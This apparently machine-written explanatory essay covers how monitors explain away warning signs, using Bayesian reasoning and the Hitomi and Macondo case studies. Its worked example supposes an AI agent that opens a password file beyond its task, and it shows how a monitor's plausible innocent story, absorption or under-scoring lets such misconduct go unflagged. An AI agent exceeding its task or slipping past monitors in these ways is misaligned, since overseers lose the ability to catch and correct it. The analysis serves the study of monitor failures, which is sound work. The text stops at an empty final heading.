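# How AI monitors and anomaly detectors explain away warning signs

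## What it means to explain away a warning sign

A monitor is a person, program or AI model whose job is to watch another system and raise an alarm when something is wrong. Examples include an engineer who reads pressure gauges on an oil rig, a program that scans a satellite's sensors for faults, and a language model that reads the commands another AI agent runs on a company's servers. Every monitor relies on a world model, which is whatever it uses to predict what it will observe, from a set of equations to a large neural network. The monitor compares each observation with its predictions, scores how bad things look, and raises the alarm if the score crosses an alarm threshold chosen by its designers.

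A monitor explains away an observation when it lowers the probability it assigns to one cause, such as a fault or a theft, because another cause accounts for the observation. People often reason this way, and they are usually right. But a monitor with a good model of its domain can consider many other causes, so it can find an innocent explanation for almost any odd observation, including the ones its designers built it to flag.

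### The alarm and the earthquake

The standard illustration comes from *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems* (Kim and Pearl, 1983). A Mr. Holmes gets a call from his neighbor, who can hear a burglar alarm from the direction of Holmes's house. As he prepares to rush home, he remembers that an earthquake set the alarm off last time. On the drive he hears a radio report of an earthquake 200 miles away, and a burglary now seems less likely. Before the neighbor's call, news of an earthquake would not have changed how likely he thought a burglary was, because the two are unrelated. They become linked only once he knows about the effect they share. In a 1988 passage quoted in *Unifying Computing and Cognition*, Pearl stated the general rule that a second explanation for a fact makes the first one less credible.

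Plain if-then rules cannot reproduce explaining away. The essay *Causal Diagrams and Causal Models* describes the problem early AI researchers ran into when they tried. If an alarm implies a burglar and an earthquake implies an alarm, then an earthquake implies a burglar.

Calculating the probabilities avoids this trap. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a burglary has probability 0.001 on a given day and an earthquake 0.002, and that the alarm sounds whenever either occurs and never otherwise. The alarm then raises the probability of a burglary from 0.001 to about 0.33, and the radio report of an actual earthquake lowers it back to 0.001. Holmes's memory of the last earthquake doesn't lower it, because the 0.33 already allows for the possibility of an earthquake. If Holmes had turned the car around because of the memory alone, he would have underestimated the probability of a burglary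 by a factor of more than 300.

An innocent explanation can itself be explained away. Henrion and Druzdzel, in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (2013, written around 1990), asked people to think aloud about Harry, who starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house and has either a cold or an allergy to cats. Small paw prints on the furniture suggest a cat, so the cold becomes less likely. Then a small dog barks in the next room. The dog explains the paw prints, so a cat becomes less likely and a cold more likely again. Most subjects followed this reasoning easily. They more often compared a few complete stories than traced the evidence from link to link. Henrion and Druzdzel point out that comparing stories can approximate exact probabilistic reasoning well, but leads to severe biases if the reasoner ignores a likely story or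 misjudges how probable one is.

Confirming one cause can weaken or strengthen belief in another, depending on how the causes interact. Wellman and Henrion (1993) analyzed both patterns in *Explaining 'explaining away'*. If thieves can copy a database only through an unlocked account, finding the account unlocked does not give the copying an innocent explanation, and may well make theft more likely.

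### An odd command, worked through

Take a monitor that watches an AI agent at work on a company's servers, and suppose the agent misbehaves in one session out of a hundred. That 0.01 is the prior, the probability of misconduct before the monitor has seen anything. Suppose a misbehaving agent runs a certain odd command with probability 0.5; say it opens a file of passwords that its task does not call for. Innocent work leads to the same command with probability 0.001. The command is then 500 times more probable under misconduct than under innocent work, and that figure is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule combines it with the prior to give the posterior, the probability of misconduct after the observation:

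(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.005 / 0.00599 ≈ 0.83

Suppose the monitor's world model now includes start-up scripts that open every configuration file in a folder, including the password file. Counting those scripts, the monitor estimates the probability of seeing the command in innocent work at 0.05. The likelihood ratio falls to 10 and the posterior to 0.09. But if the world model overestimates how common such scripts are, and the true probability is 0.005, the posterior should have been 0.50.

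The monitor reasons validly each time, applying the same rule to the same prior and the same command. The only error is in how probable it took the story to be. This error is easy to make because the monitor chooses an after-the-fact explanation for its fit, so the explanation always fits. The start-up script explains the command perfectly whether the script runs in one innocent session in twenty or one in two hundred. A good fit therefore makes a story feel convincing but doesn't help distinguish a good story from a bad one.

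The harm this error does depends on the threshold for flagging a session. If a missed case is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold should be a posterior probability of 0.1, where the expected harms of flagging and not flagging are equal. In 10,000 sessions, 100 involve misconduct, and 50 of those show the command. At the true rate of 0.005, about 50 innocent sessions show it too. A monitor that uses the true rate flags all 100 sessions that show the command and is wrong about half of them. Its false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, is 0.5%. Its miss rate, the share of bad cases it fails to flag, is 50%, because half of the misconduct never produces the command. A monitor that uses a rate of 0.05 for innocent sessions calculates a posterior of 0.09, just under the threshold, and flags nothing. It avoids the 50 false alarms but misses 50 more cases of misconduct,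 each nine times as harmful as a false alarm.

If the scripts had really been that common, not flagging the command would have been correct, though narrowly. Flagging it would have caught the same 50 cases but raised 495 false alarms, or 9.9 per case caught, slightly above the acceptable limit of nine.

### The posterior and surprise

A posterior compares only the hypotheses on the monitor's list. If the truth is missing from the list, the probabilities still add up to one, and one of the listed hypotheses still gets the highest probability. The statistician George Box built a theory of scientific method around this limitation. In *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (1982), he argued that science needs two kinds of inference, estimation and criticism, and that statisticians keep trying to make do with one. In estimation, they assume the model is true and work out what the data imply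 within it. In criticism, they check whether the data could plausibly have come from that model at all. The posterior is enough for estimation, but on Box's account it can't show whether the model is adequate.

In his illustration, an investigator considers three models, whose posterior probabilities after some data are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, so the third looks almost certain. But suppose a fourth model, which nobody has thought of, is a thousand times more probable on the same data than the other three together. If the investigator had included it, its posterior would have been 0.999, and the third model's would have dropped to about 0.001.

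Surprise can expose a bad list. It measures how improbable the observation was under everything the world model allows, and is calculated as minus the logarithm of that probability. The overall probability of the odd command is 0.00599, the denominator of the fraction above, so its surprise is about 7.4 bits using a base-2 logarithm. Bayes' rule divides by that probability but doesn't otherwise use it.

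The exact record of any long session is very improbable, so its improbability has to be compared with that of other possible results. Box therefore asked how often the model, if true, would produce a result at least as improbable as the one observed. In his example, an experimenter plans ten trials, and the prior for the success rate centers on 0.2. If three trials succeed, results at least that improbable turn up 42% of the time under the model, which gives no reason to question it. If eight succeed, the figure is 0.13%. Bayes' rule still yields a well-formed posterior in that case, but it centers on 0.4, far from both the 0.2 of the prior and the 0.8 of the data. With a sharp enough prior, the posterior would stay near 0.2 whatever happened in the trials, and only the predictive check could discredit the model. Bailey and Box (1980) concluded in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model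 Criticism* that the posterior should be used only after the predictive check has failed to discredit the model.

*Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (2025) draws this division less strictly. It grants that the usual posterior may not reveal a bad fit, but proposes re-expressing the model in quantities called u-values, whose posterior does carry information about fit. Predictive checks also have problems. In the common version, an analyst fits a model to the data, simulates new data from the fitted model and compares a chosen statistic in the two. *CriticAL* (2024) builds on this method to automate criticism with language models. *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2019) objects that the method uses the data twice, to fit the model and then to test it, so the resulting probabilities can be uncalibrated. It tests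 on held-out data instead. The objection applies directly to monitors, because a world model that has already learned from a set of logs is a poor basis for deciding whether those logs are strange.

Suppose an alarm on surprise fires on the most improbable 1% of sessions. Even when the world model is perfect and nobody is misbehaving, it will raise about 100 false alarms in every 10,000 sessions. It also indicates only that something rare has happened, not whether the cause was a burglar or an earthquake.

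In the odd-command example, a false story lowers both the posterior and the surprise, so neither quantity compensates for the other.

| What the monitor assumes | Probability of the command in innocent work | Posterior for misconduct | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No innocent story | 0.001 | 0.83 | 7.4 bits |
| A story, believed common | 0.05 | 0.09 | 4.2 bits |
| The story at its true rate | 0.005 | 0.50 | 6.7 bits |

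The richer world model assigns the command a higher probability in innocent work, which makes both misconduct less probable and the command less surprising. Some evidence of the error remains, but only across many sessions. The monitor's figures imply that about 545 sessions in 10,000 will contain the command, but about 100 do. A monitor that judges each session separately never makes that comparison.

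### Why explaining away is usually right

Most odd observations have innocent causes, and people would soon ignore a monitor that treated every one as a real warning. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, goes further and argues that holding on to a belief against contrary evidence can be fully rational. His examples come from astronomy. The orbit of Uranus departed from Newton's predictions, and in 1845 Le Verrier and Adams separately calculated that the gravity of an unseen planet would explain the irregularities. A year later astronomers found the planet, Neptune, by telescope. Le Verrier then tried to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing it, and Le Verrier died convinced that it existed. General relativity eventually explained Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

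Gershman's analysis separates a central hypothesis from the auxiliary assumptions that connect it to observations. When an observation contradicts the two together, the blame falls mostly on whichever was less secure. Let h be the central hypothesis and a the auxiliary assumption. In the simple case where the observation rules out the pair and does nothing else, the new probability of h is

P(h) × (1 − P(a given h)) / (1 − P(a given h) × P(h))

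Suppose a monitor assigns a 90% probability to an agent behaving and, if it is behaving, a 50% probability to the assumption that no routine script opens the password file. When the file is opened, the probability that the agent is behaving falls only to 82%. If the monitor had been 90% sure that no routine script opens the file, that probability would have fallen to 47%. Gershman stresses that this resistance follows from the probabilities and needs no motive. He also finds no formal mark of an illegitimate excuse, because an after-the-fact hypothesis is good or bad depending on its prior and its likelihood. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) treats the prior as a testable part of the model, like the rest.

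All of this supports the view that a better world model should make a better monitor. If the model accounts for start-up scripts, the monitor stops sending users needless alerts about them. A more precise model also makes real faults easier to detect. If it predicts a temperature to within a tenth of a degree instead of five degrees, a drift of one degree stands out. And if the probabilities are correct, an alarm rule based on the posterior and the losses from each kind of error has the lowest expected loss of any rule that uses the same observations, so deliberately leaving knowledge out of the model cannot improve on it.

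The whole argument depends on the monitor's probabilities being correct, and they are hardest to get right for the rare events where the monitor most needs them. Because nearly all sessions are ordinary, a world model can get steadily better at predicting them while its probability for one rare command stays wrong by a factor of ten. The rare command barely affects its average accuracy. A company with logs of work it knows to be innocent can correct this by counting how often the command appears in them. If innocent work produced the command in 5% of sessions, the chance of finding none in 100 independent sessions would be about 0.6%. If the true rate were 0.5%, the chance would be about 61%. When an explanation is too specific to count, the monitor can look for something else that would have to be true if the explanation were correct. Neptune had to be visible in a telescope, and a start-up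 script should appear in the machine's list of scheduled jobs.

That search can also go wrong through confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or interpret evidence so that it supports what one already believes. The psychologist Peter Wason's rule-discovery study is the classic demonstration of biased seeking. Confirmation bias differs from explaining away, which can happen without bias, as when the monitor in the example applied Bayes' rule correctly to a wrong number. The monitor would have been biased if it had looked for the script but never for signs of theft, or if it had judged scripts to be common because it already trusted the agent.

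### Four ways to lose a warning

A monitor *discards* a warning by rejecting it as a faulty measurement. *Psychological Responses to Anomalous Data* (Chinn and Brewer, 1992) collects cases of this from science and the classroom. In one, a teacher dropped two blocks of different weights to show that they land together. Two pupils who believed that heavy things fall faster decided that the blocks had landed at different times and that the drop was too short to show it. Discarding is often right, since instruments do fail. But Box reported a worry among statisticians that automatically giving less weight to peculiar readings may draw attention away from clues to something new. The essay *I defy the data* recommends that anyone who rejects a result say so openly, and that the result then become a priority for replication.

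An *excused* warning is one that the monitor notices and accepts as real but explains as innocent, as with the odd command. In Chinn and Brewer's parallel example, Alvarez took the high concentration of iridium in the clay layer from the end of the Cretaceous as evidence of a meteor impact. Some scientists accepted the measurement but attributed the iridium to ordinary seepage from the limestone above.

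A warning is *absorbed* when the world model predicts or reproduces it, so it never registers as surprising. Suppose a company trains a detector on a year of server logs, and a thief was copying files every night of that year. The detector will predict tonight's copying accurately, so nothing will trigger an explanation that a reviewer could examine.

In the last kind, *under-scored*, the monitor recognizes the sign as bad but scores it below the alarm threshold. A language model might accurately write that the agent had no legitimate reason to open the password file, but give the session a 4 when the alarm starts at 5. Several low scores might still trigger an alarm if a later step combines them.

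All of these differ from not noticing, where the sign never reaches the monitor's judgment because the log was switched off or nobody looked at the gauge. More sensors or more attention can fix that, but they will do little for a monitor that already has the reading. Absorption is the easiest to confuse with not noticing, since nothing happens in either case. An engineer can tell them apart by checking what the world model predicted for that moment. If the monitor received the reading and the prediction closely matched it, the model absorbed the sign.

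Chinn and Brewer's own list has seven responses to anomalous data. The last is changing the theory, and a companion paper, *Factors that Influence How People Respond to Anomalous Data*, classes the other six as ways of protecting it. Chinn and Brewer also ran an experiment in which 54 undergraduates read about the meteor theory of the Cretaceous extinctions and then read evidence against it. The students rejected the evidence in 52 of 93 responses, reinterpreted it in 8 and changed theories in 29. Some students' texts included a reason to reject the evidence, and others' included a way to reinterpret it, but only two students used each. The rest seemed to rely on what they already knew, for instance that some organisms can live without light. Chinn and Brewer concluded that background knowledge strongly affects how people respond to anomalies, and that knowledge supplied by a text may be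 less accessible than a student's own. They added that this explanation of why their manipulation failed was itself an example of reinterpretation.

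## The Hitomi satellite, which rejected its own star tracker

Hitomi was an X-ray observatory that Japan's space agency, JAXA, launched on February 17, 2016, to study black holes and clusters of galaxies. It cost $273 million, according to Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?* (2016), and it broke apart in orbit on March 26, before regular observations had begun. In its *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), JAXA used the last telemetry, simulations and design records to trace the cause of the loss. The trouble began when the control software discarded correct star tracker readings under a rule the designers had chosen deliberately.

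### How Hitomi estimated its orientation

Gyroscopes measured the satellite's turning rate 32 times a second, and software added up those rates to get an angle. A small constant error in the rate, called a bias, therefore grew into a large error in the angle. In JAXA's example, a bias of 0.01 degrees per second becomes an error of 0.1 degrees after ten seconds. The star tracker, a camera that matches its images against known star positions, measured the angle directly. It did so only four times a second, with an error of about 8.8 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), but its errors did not build up.

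A Kalman filter combined the two. This standard algorithm predicts the next measurement, compares it with the actual one and corrects itself by part of the difference. Simplified to one axis, the cycle runs as follows:

1. predicted angle = last angle + (gyroscope rate − estimated bias) × time elapsed
2. residual = star tracker angle − predicted angle
3. new angle = predicted angle + K × residual
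4. new bias estimate = old bias estimate − L × residual

The gains K and L determine how far one tracker reading moves the estimates. For the angle, K = P / (P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction's error and R is the variance of the tracker's error. If the two variances are equal, K is 0.5. If the prediction's typical error is ten times the tracker's, K is 0.99 and the filter almost entirely replaces its prediction with the reading. Over many cycles, the bias estimate settles near the true value. The software can then subtract it and keep an accurate angle estimate while the Earth blocks the tracker's view.

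### The 1-degree rule

Engineers often add a check between the second and third steps, called residual editing, which makes the filter skip the correction if the residual is too large. This protects the estimate from bad sensor readings. Suppose a star tracker mistakes one star for another and gives an angle that is 5 degrees off. Even with a gain of only 0.01, that reading would shift the estimate by 180 arcseconds, and JAXA required Hitomi's orientation estimate to be accurate to within 3 arcseconds on two axes.

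Many filters scale the limit to P + R, so that it widens when the prediction is uncertain. Hitomi's limit was 1 degree. JAXA gave two reasons for rejecting tracker readings beyond it: the tracker had sporadic noise, and the gyroscopes alone were accurate enough to give ground controllers time to deal with any problem. The second reason holds for a gyroscope in its normal state. JAXA put the original bias at 0.3 degrees per hour, so even uncorrected, the angle would take more than three hours to drift by 1 degree.

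A 1-degree gap is about 400 times the tracker's usual error, so ordinary noise would almost never produce one. It meant that something had gone wrong in either the tracker or the prediction, but the rule treated it only as a tracker fault.

### Four minutes on March 26

At 03:22 Japan time, nine minutes after passing out of contact with its main ground station, Hitomi finished turning from the Crab Nebula toward a distant galaxy. The Earth then blocked the star tracker's view. At about 04:10 the tracker locked onto stars again, and the software reset the filter.

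The designers had set high gains for the period after a reset so that the estimates would settle quickly and leave more time for observing. High gains also make the first estimates erratic. One degree per hour equals one arcsecond per second, so an error of 8.8 arcseconds between two readings a quarter of a second apart looks like a bias of 35 degrees per hour. The bias estimate had also risen sharply after earlier maneuvers, and each time steady tracker readings had soon brought it back down.

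This time the tracker lost its lock almost immediately. JAXA concluded that the tracker had too few usable stars because a setting was still at its default value. The bias estimate froze at 21.7 degrees per hour. The gyroscopes correctly measured almost no rotation, but the software subtracted the false bias and calculated that the satellite was turning. To counter this, it used the reaction wheels, heavy flywheels that turn a satellite one way by spinning the other way, and Hitomi actually began to turn. From then on, the software's estimate showed the satellite holding steady on its target.

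The estimate drifted from the truth at 21.7 degrees per hour, or 1 degree every 2 minutes and 46 seconds. The tracker was working again by 04:14, about four minutes after the reset, but the gap had reached roughly 1.4 degrees. The filter rejected every correct reading as a fault, and the gap kept growing. If the tracker had recovered within two and a half minutes, the filter would have accepted its readings and corrected the bias.

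Hitomi carried a second star tracker, but it did not help. On March 26 the team was using only one because it had not finished adjusting the trackers' settings. Even with both in use, the designers had configured the software to use neither if one was lost, because switching between them disturbed the satellite's pointing. JAXA lists 19 earlier episodes of tracker trouble in orbit, including one in which a tracker lost its lock eight times in 50 seconds. The control team had made no substantive report of these episodes to the safety staff at JAXA's space science institute.

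### Other signs of trouble

Hitomi sent telemetry during three passes over stations in Spain and Australia between 05:49 and 10:04. The solar panels were turning away from the sun, so power was low, and some parts were hotter than expected and others colder. By the last pass the reaction wheels held 112 newton-meter-seconds of angular momentum, against a limit of 120. Magnetic coils normally drain that momentum by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field, but they cannot work properly when the software has the satellite's orientation wrong. The star tracker was still giving good data, and JAXA's investigators later used its rejected readings to work out how fast the satellite had really been turning.

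Hitomi had an automatic check that was supposed to put the satellite into safe mode if its solar panels pointed too far from the sun. But the check calculated the sun's direction from the same faulty orientation estimate, so it always passed. The satellite also carried a separate sun sensor, but the designers left it out of the check because it measured accurately over only 20 degrees, while the panels could point up to 30 degrees from the sun during normal observing. Using the sensor could have triggered safe mode unnecessarily, and the project wanted uninterrupted observations.

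They also considered triggering safe mode whenever the sun was more than 41 degrees off, but decided against it. On the last pass the sun was about 123 degrees off. At 21.7 degrees per hour, the satellite would have needed nearly four hours to turn from 41 to 123 degrees, so that trigger would have tripped by about 06:20, more than four hours before the break-up.

The telemetry included a count of consecutive missed tracker updates. The designers had discussed having the software act on this count, but left it to ground controllers, and nobody gave the controllers adequate instructions. Spaceflight101's *Cutting Corners & Lack of Operational Protocols doomed Japan’s Hitomi Observatory* attributes the lack of response on all three passes to those missing instructions. JAXA's account also suggests a simpler reason. Since March 17 the team had used overseas passes only to measure the satellite's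 distance, and nobody monitored the telemetry, so nobody on the ground noticed the warning that the software was rejecting the tracker's readings.

### The thruster error

Shortly after 10:04 the wheels reached their limit, and the software switched to a safe mode that uses thrusters to turn the panels back to the sun. The thruster settings were wrong. The team had uploaded them on February 28, after Hitomi extended a boom that changed its mass distribution. The operator who prepared the settings, at a support company, did not know that certain negative numbers had to be converted to positive ones by hand. A colleague asked another operator aloud to run a simulation but did not make clear that the new settings needed testing, and nobody checked for a result. JAXA then ordered the upload without confirming that anyone had tested the settings.

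With those settings, the thrusters kept pushing the same way even when the software commanded the opposite. The spin increased until the solar panels and the boom tore off, at about 10:37 by JAXA's estimate. JAXA calculated that the boom would fail at 90 to 125 degrees per second and the panels at about 150. The rotation caused by rejecting the tracker's readings was 0.006 degrees per second, far too slow to damage anything. The rejected readings led to the emergency, but with correct thruster settings the safe mode would probably have saved the satellite.

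### What JAXA changed

After the accident, JAXA adopted a rule that a satellite should not reject its star tracker and rely on its own estimate for long. When tracker data are unusable, the software should judge the orientation from independent measurements, such as sun sensor readings or the power from the solar panels. Operators should normally upload only settings tested before launch, and should simulate any others before uploading them. JAXA found four other missions that needed particular care, and engineers on one were already developing a way to find the sun from solar panel output.

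Hitomi's replacement, XRISM, launched in September 2023. *X線分光撮像衛星(XRISM)プロジェクト移行審査の結果について* (Kuninaka and Maejima, 2018), JAXA's report on the review that approved the project, describes a redesigned attitude system with no newly developed components, whereas Hitomi's star tracker had been a new design. JAXA also separated the jobs of project manager and lead scientist, which one person had held on Hitomi.

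XRISM has three star trackers and a sun sensor that measures out to 64 degrees either side, as Tashiro, Maejima and colleagues (2020) explain in *Status of x-ray imaging and spectroscopy mission (XRISM)*. Its software compares its estimates of the sun angle and the orientation with the sensors' measurements. A large enough disagreement starts a fault procedure, whereas on Hitomi it only caused the software to ignore the tracker. XRISM's software resets or switches to backup equipment, and enters safe mode if that fails. It also rejects thruster settings that are mathematically inconsistent, and shuts off the thrusters if the satellite spins too fast. Hitomi's main station could not reach it for about 15 hours at a stretch. For XRISM, JAXA planned extra ground stations and software that checks the telemetry and alerts staff.

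These checks have not reduced observing time so far. *X線分光撮像衛星（XRISM）の運用状況について* (Fujimoto and Watanabe, 2026) reports about 420 changes of orientation by the end of July 2026, with no fault response and no safe mode since observations began. If each maneuver carries the same independent risk, that record makes a false alarm rate above 1% per maneuver unlikely. We can infer little about the miss rate from it, because the absence of alarms doesn't tell us whether the checks would catch an error like Hitomi's.

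### When the rejections keep coming

An obvious remedy is to count repeated rejections as evidence against the prediction. Suppose one tracker reading in 1,000 is an isolated glitch, one reset in 1,000 leaves the filter's estimate badly wrong, and one reset in 5,000 is followed by a lasting tracker fault. After a single rejected reading, there is about a 45% chance that the reading was a glitch, a 45% chance that the estimate is wrong, and a 9% chance that the tracker is broken. Ignoring one reading is reasonable, since another will arrive in a quarter of a second. But ten rejections in a row are almost certainly not independent glitches, which leaves an 83% chance that the estimate is wrong and a 17% chance that the tracker is broken.

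Ten thousand more rejections would not change those last two figures, because rejections are equally likely whether the estimate is wrong or the tracker is broken. A filter that always switched to the tracker after ten rejections would therefore turn a correctly pointed satellite to follow a faulty sensor one time in six. The same dilemma arises when a sensor is accurate but slow. *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* points out that residual editing can reject an accurate measurement just because it arrives late, but that repeatedly using late measurements can build up errors until the filter diverges.

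A NASA technical bulletin on navigation filters (2020) recommends letting operators override the rejection test, restart the filter from a backup that no measurement has altered, and reset the filter's stated uncertainty without changing its estimate. Raising the stated uncertainty increases the gain and widens any rejection limit scaled to it, so the filter begins to accept readings it had been rejecting. Hitomi's limit was fixed, so this would not have widened it. None of these commands helps if no operator is watching.

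Software can judge better when it has evidence that distinguishes a wrong bias estimate from a tracker fault. On Hitomi, the gap grew steadily at 21.7 degrees per hour, the same figure as the filter's bias estimate. A wrong bias produces that pattern, whereas a tracker locked onto the wrong stars would more likely be off by a constant angle. A second instrument provides even better evidence. According to *Evaluation of the initial pointing accuracy of XRISM* (2024), XRISM updates its orientation only when at least two trackers are active, and otherwise relies on gyroscopes. If two trackers agree, a fault in one of them is unlikely to explain the gap, but this evidence is weaker if they share a design. Hitomi's two trackers had the same kinds of trouble in orbit. A sun sensor is much less precise, but it is unlikely to fail for the same reason as a star tracker, and the error on Hitomi had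 grown to about 40 degrees within two hours.

If no such evidence is available, the software can enter safe mode without deciding which instrument is at fault. The satellite then loses observing time when a tracker breaks, which Hitomi's designers were trying to avoid. But the software could have waited a long time before switching, because nearly six hours passed between the tracker's recovery and the firing of the thrusters. If it had switched after 30 minutes of continuous rejection, it would have ignored any fault that cleared up sooner, and the satellite would have drifted only about 11 degrees. JAXA's analysis indicates that an early switch to safe mode would have reset the bias estimate and used the reaction wheels instead of the thrusters, whose settings were faulty.

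## The Macondo well, where failed pressure tests were explained as normal

Hitomi's software rejected its star tracker while nobody on the ground was watching, but at Macondo, an oil well BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, experienced people watched the gauges and discussed them at length. On April 20, 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon rig ran a pressure test that showed three times that oil and gas were leaking into the well. The crew and BP's representatives accepted that the odd pressure was real but explained it away. The well blew out that night, killing eleven people and causing the largest offshore oil spill in US history. The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling reconstructs the test from pressure records, testimony and interview notes.

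### What the test checks

BP had finished drilling and planned to leave the well sealed until another rig came to prepare it for production. During drilling, a column of heavy fluid called mud had filled the well and the riser, the wide pipe that ran up to the rig a mile above. Its weight kept the oil and gas in the rock. Before leaving, the crew had to replace much of the mud with lighter seawater, and the cement at the bottom of the well would then have to hold the oil and gas back by itself. The crew ran three kinds of pressure test that day, but only the negative pressure test checked this cement. It imitates the conditions after the rig leaves:

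1. The crew pumps seawater down the drill pipe, which pushes the mud out of the upper part of the well and into the riser.
2. It closes the annular preventer, a thick rubber ring on the seabed that seals around the drill pipe. The mud in the riser no longer presses on the well.
3. It opens the drill pipe at the rig and lets fluid out until the pressure falls to zero. Drillers call this bleeding.
4. It closes the pipe and watches the gauge.

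If the cement is sound, the pressure stays at zero and nothing flows when the pipe is open. Rising pressure means something is entering the well.

The crew could also take the reading on the kill line, a narrow pipe from the rig to the equipment on the seabed. The National Commission compares the drill pipe and the kill line to two straws in one glass of water. When both are open to the well, they should behave alike.

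### Three failed attempts

To keep the mud and seawater apart, the crew pumped a buffer fluid, called spacer, between them. BP used 454 barrels of spacer, more than twice the usual amount, and made it from leftover material designed to plug cracks in rock. Once this material had been through the well, BP could dump it at sea instead of paying to dispose of it ashore as hazardous waste. The spacer was nearly twice as dense as seawater, so some of it probably sank below the preventer, where it could distort the test results.

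When the crew closed the preventer at 4:53 p.m., the first drill pipe reading was 2,325 pounds per square inch (psi), about 700 too high. The crew lowered the drill pipe pressure to match the kill line and opened the kill line to the well, but the two pressures moved apart. Some people apparently blamed mud left in the kill line. The crew could have pumped in more seawater to clear out any stray spacer and started again, but went on without doing so.

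Just before 5:00 the crew tried to bleed the pressure in the drill pipe to zero. It would not fall below 260 psi, and it rose to 1,262 psi when they closed the pipe.

The crew then found a real and fairly harmless cause. Spacer was leaking down past the preventer, so the fluid level in the riser was falling. Jimmy Harrell was the rig manager for Transocean, which owned the rig and employed the drilling crew. He told the crew to tighten the seal. They refilled the riser, and the level held.

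This was a good explanation. It could account for the pressure, it implied a falling fluid level that people could see, and the repair worked. It also implied that the pressure would stay at zero after the repair. At 5:26 the crew bled the drill pipe to zero, closed it, and watched the pressure rise to 773 psi. It would probably have gone higher if they had not started bleeding it again. The preventer had been leaking, but the well was leaking too. Because the preventer was sealed by then, the National Commission sees no explanation for this second rise except failed cement.

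The crew bled the well a third time, now through the kill line. The drill pipe pressure dropped almost to zero, then climbed to 1,400 psi over the next 30 to 40 minutes. Later analysis showed that the gauge would have read roughly the same with no cement in the well.

### The "bladder effect"

BP's two well site leaders on the rig, Bob Kaluza and Don Vidrine, were changing shifts around this time. Both were concerned about the 1,400 psi. According to the BP witnesses, Jason Anderson, a Transocean drilling supervisor, told them it was a "bladder effect". He said the heavy mud in the riser was pushing down on the rubber preventer, which passed the pressure into the well and up the drill pipe. He reportedly said this happened all the time, and Dewey Revette, the driller, said he had seen it before. Lee Lambert, a BP trainee, asked about the effect and accepted the answer, but after the blowout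 he agreed that it made no sense.

Every industry expert the National Commission's investigators spoke to said there is no such effect. Even if the mud had caused the pressure, bleeding the lines would have removed it. The crew had bled the well three times, and each time the pressure came back. The effect should also have shown up on both lines, since they opened into the same space below the preventer.

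The group then moved the test to the kill line. Vidrine insisted on this, at least partly because BP's permit specified that line, though the National Commission thinks the drill pipe result worried him too. The crew bled off less than a barrel, and for 30 minutes from about 7:15 the kill line neither flowed nor built up pressure. That result alone would have been a pass, but the pressure on the drill pipe was still 1,400 psi.

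With one gauge at zero and the other at 1,400, at least one was not measuring the pressure in the well. The kill line was the obvious place to look for a fault. Bleeding it an hour earlier had lowered the drill pipe pressure, so the two had been connected then, and the line had probably become blocked since. The spacer may have clogged it. Other suggested causes are a valve closed by mistake, leftover mud, and frozen gas, but each explanation has problems and the cause may never be known.

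The group instead took the zero as the result and used the bladder effect to explain the 1,400 psi on the drill pipe. Kaluza later told BP's investigators that the theory had come up twice, first to explain the rise in drill pipe pressure and then to explain how that pressure could remain while nothing flowed from the kill line. In his version, the rubber let pressure through but stopped the flow. Vidrine kept talking about the 1,400 psi for so long that the crew found it funny, but he eventually accepted the test. Shortly before 9:00 he told Mark Hafle, a BP engineer in Houston, that the team had run into problems with the test and resolved them.

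### How good the record is

The pressures come from electronic records, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. The volumes are less certain. Three witnesses put the first bleed at 23 to 25 barrels, but other accounts differ, and estimates for the third bleed range from 3 to 15 barrels.

The evidence about who proposed the bladder effect is weaker still. It consists of Lambert's testimony and the notes BP's investigators took when they interviewed Kaluza and Vidrine, both of whom declined to speak to the National Commission's team. Anderson and Revette died on the rig. Transocean disputes the BP accounts, and BP's employees had an obvious interest in attributing the idea to a contractor. Still, the three accounts agree, and the investigators found no testimony or document that contradicted them.

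Kaluza's own belief in the bladder effect is better documented. After the blowout, he emailed BP's management arguing that it was real. The email doesn't show who thought of it first.

### Readings that nobody had predicted

Nobody involved appears to have worked out beforehand what the gauges should show or how much fluid should come back. The National Commission gives the figures needed for a comparison:

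| Step | Expected if the well was sound and correctly prepared | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Preventer closed, 4:53 | 1,610 psi on the drill pipe | 2,325 psi |
| Drill pipe bled, 5:26 | 3 to 5 barrels returned, then a steady 0 psi | About 15 barrels, then a rise to 773 psi |
| Well bled through the kill line, 5:53 | A steady 0 psi on the drill pipe | A rise to 1,400 psi |
| Kill line test, from 7:15 | 0 psi on both lines | 0 psi on the kill line, 1,400 psi on the drill pipe |

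The expected volume was easy to estimate from a different test that morning, in which the crew had needed about 6.5 barrels to raise the pressure in the well from zero to 2,500 psi. At that rate, releasing 1,262 psi should return about 3.3 barrels. The crew got about 15, so at least ten barrels, or 420 gallons, had come from somewhere else. The leak in the preventer should not have been the source, because the crew had just sealed it.

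A written prediction would have made the bladder effect harder to accept. Without one, the group had only a puzzling pressure to explain, and the theory seemed to fit it. If they had written down "3 to 5 barrels" beforehand, they would also have had to explain ten extra barrels of fluid, which mud pressing on a rubber seal could not have added to the well.

Other BP well site leaders routinely did such calculations. A Transocean supervisor, Randy Ezell, recalled that Anderson had a form listing expected drill pipe pressures, but no account of the test mentions anyone using it. BP's engineers never wrote down what would count as a pass, and one version of the procedure contained little more than an instruction to conduct the test. Kaluza admitted that "we didn't talk about what if the negative test fails."

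### What a false alarm would have cost

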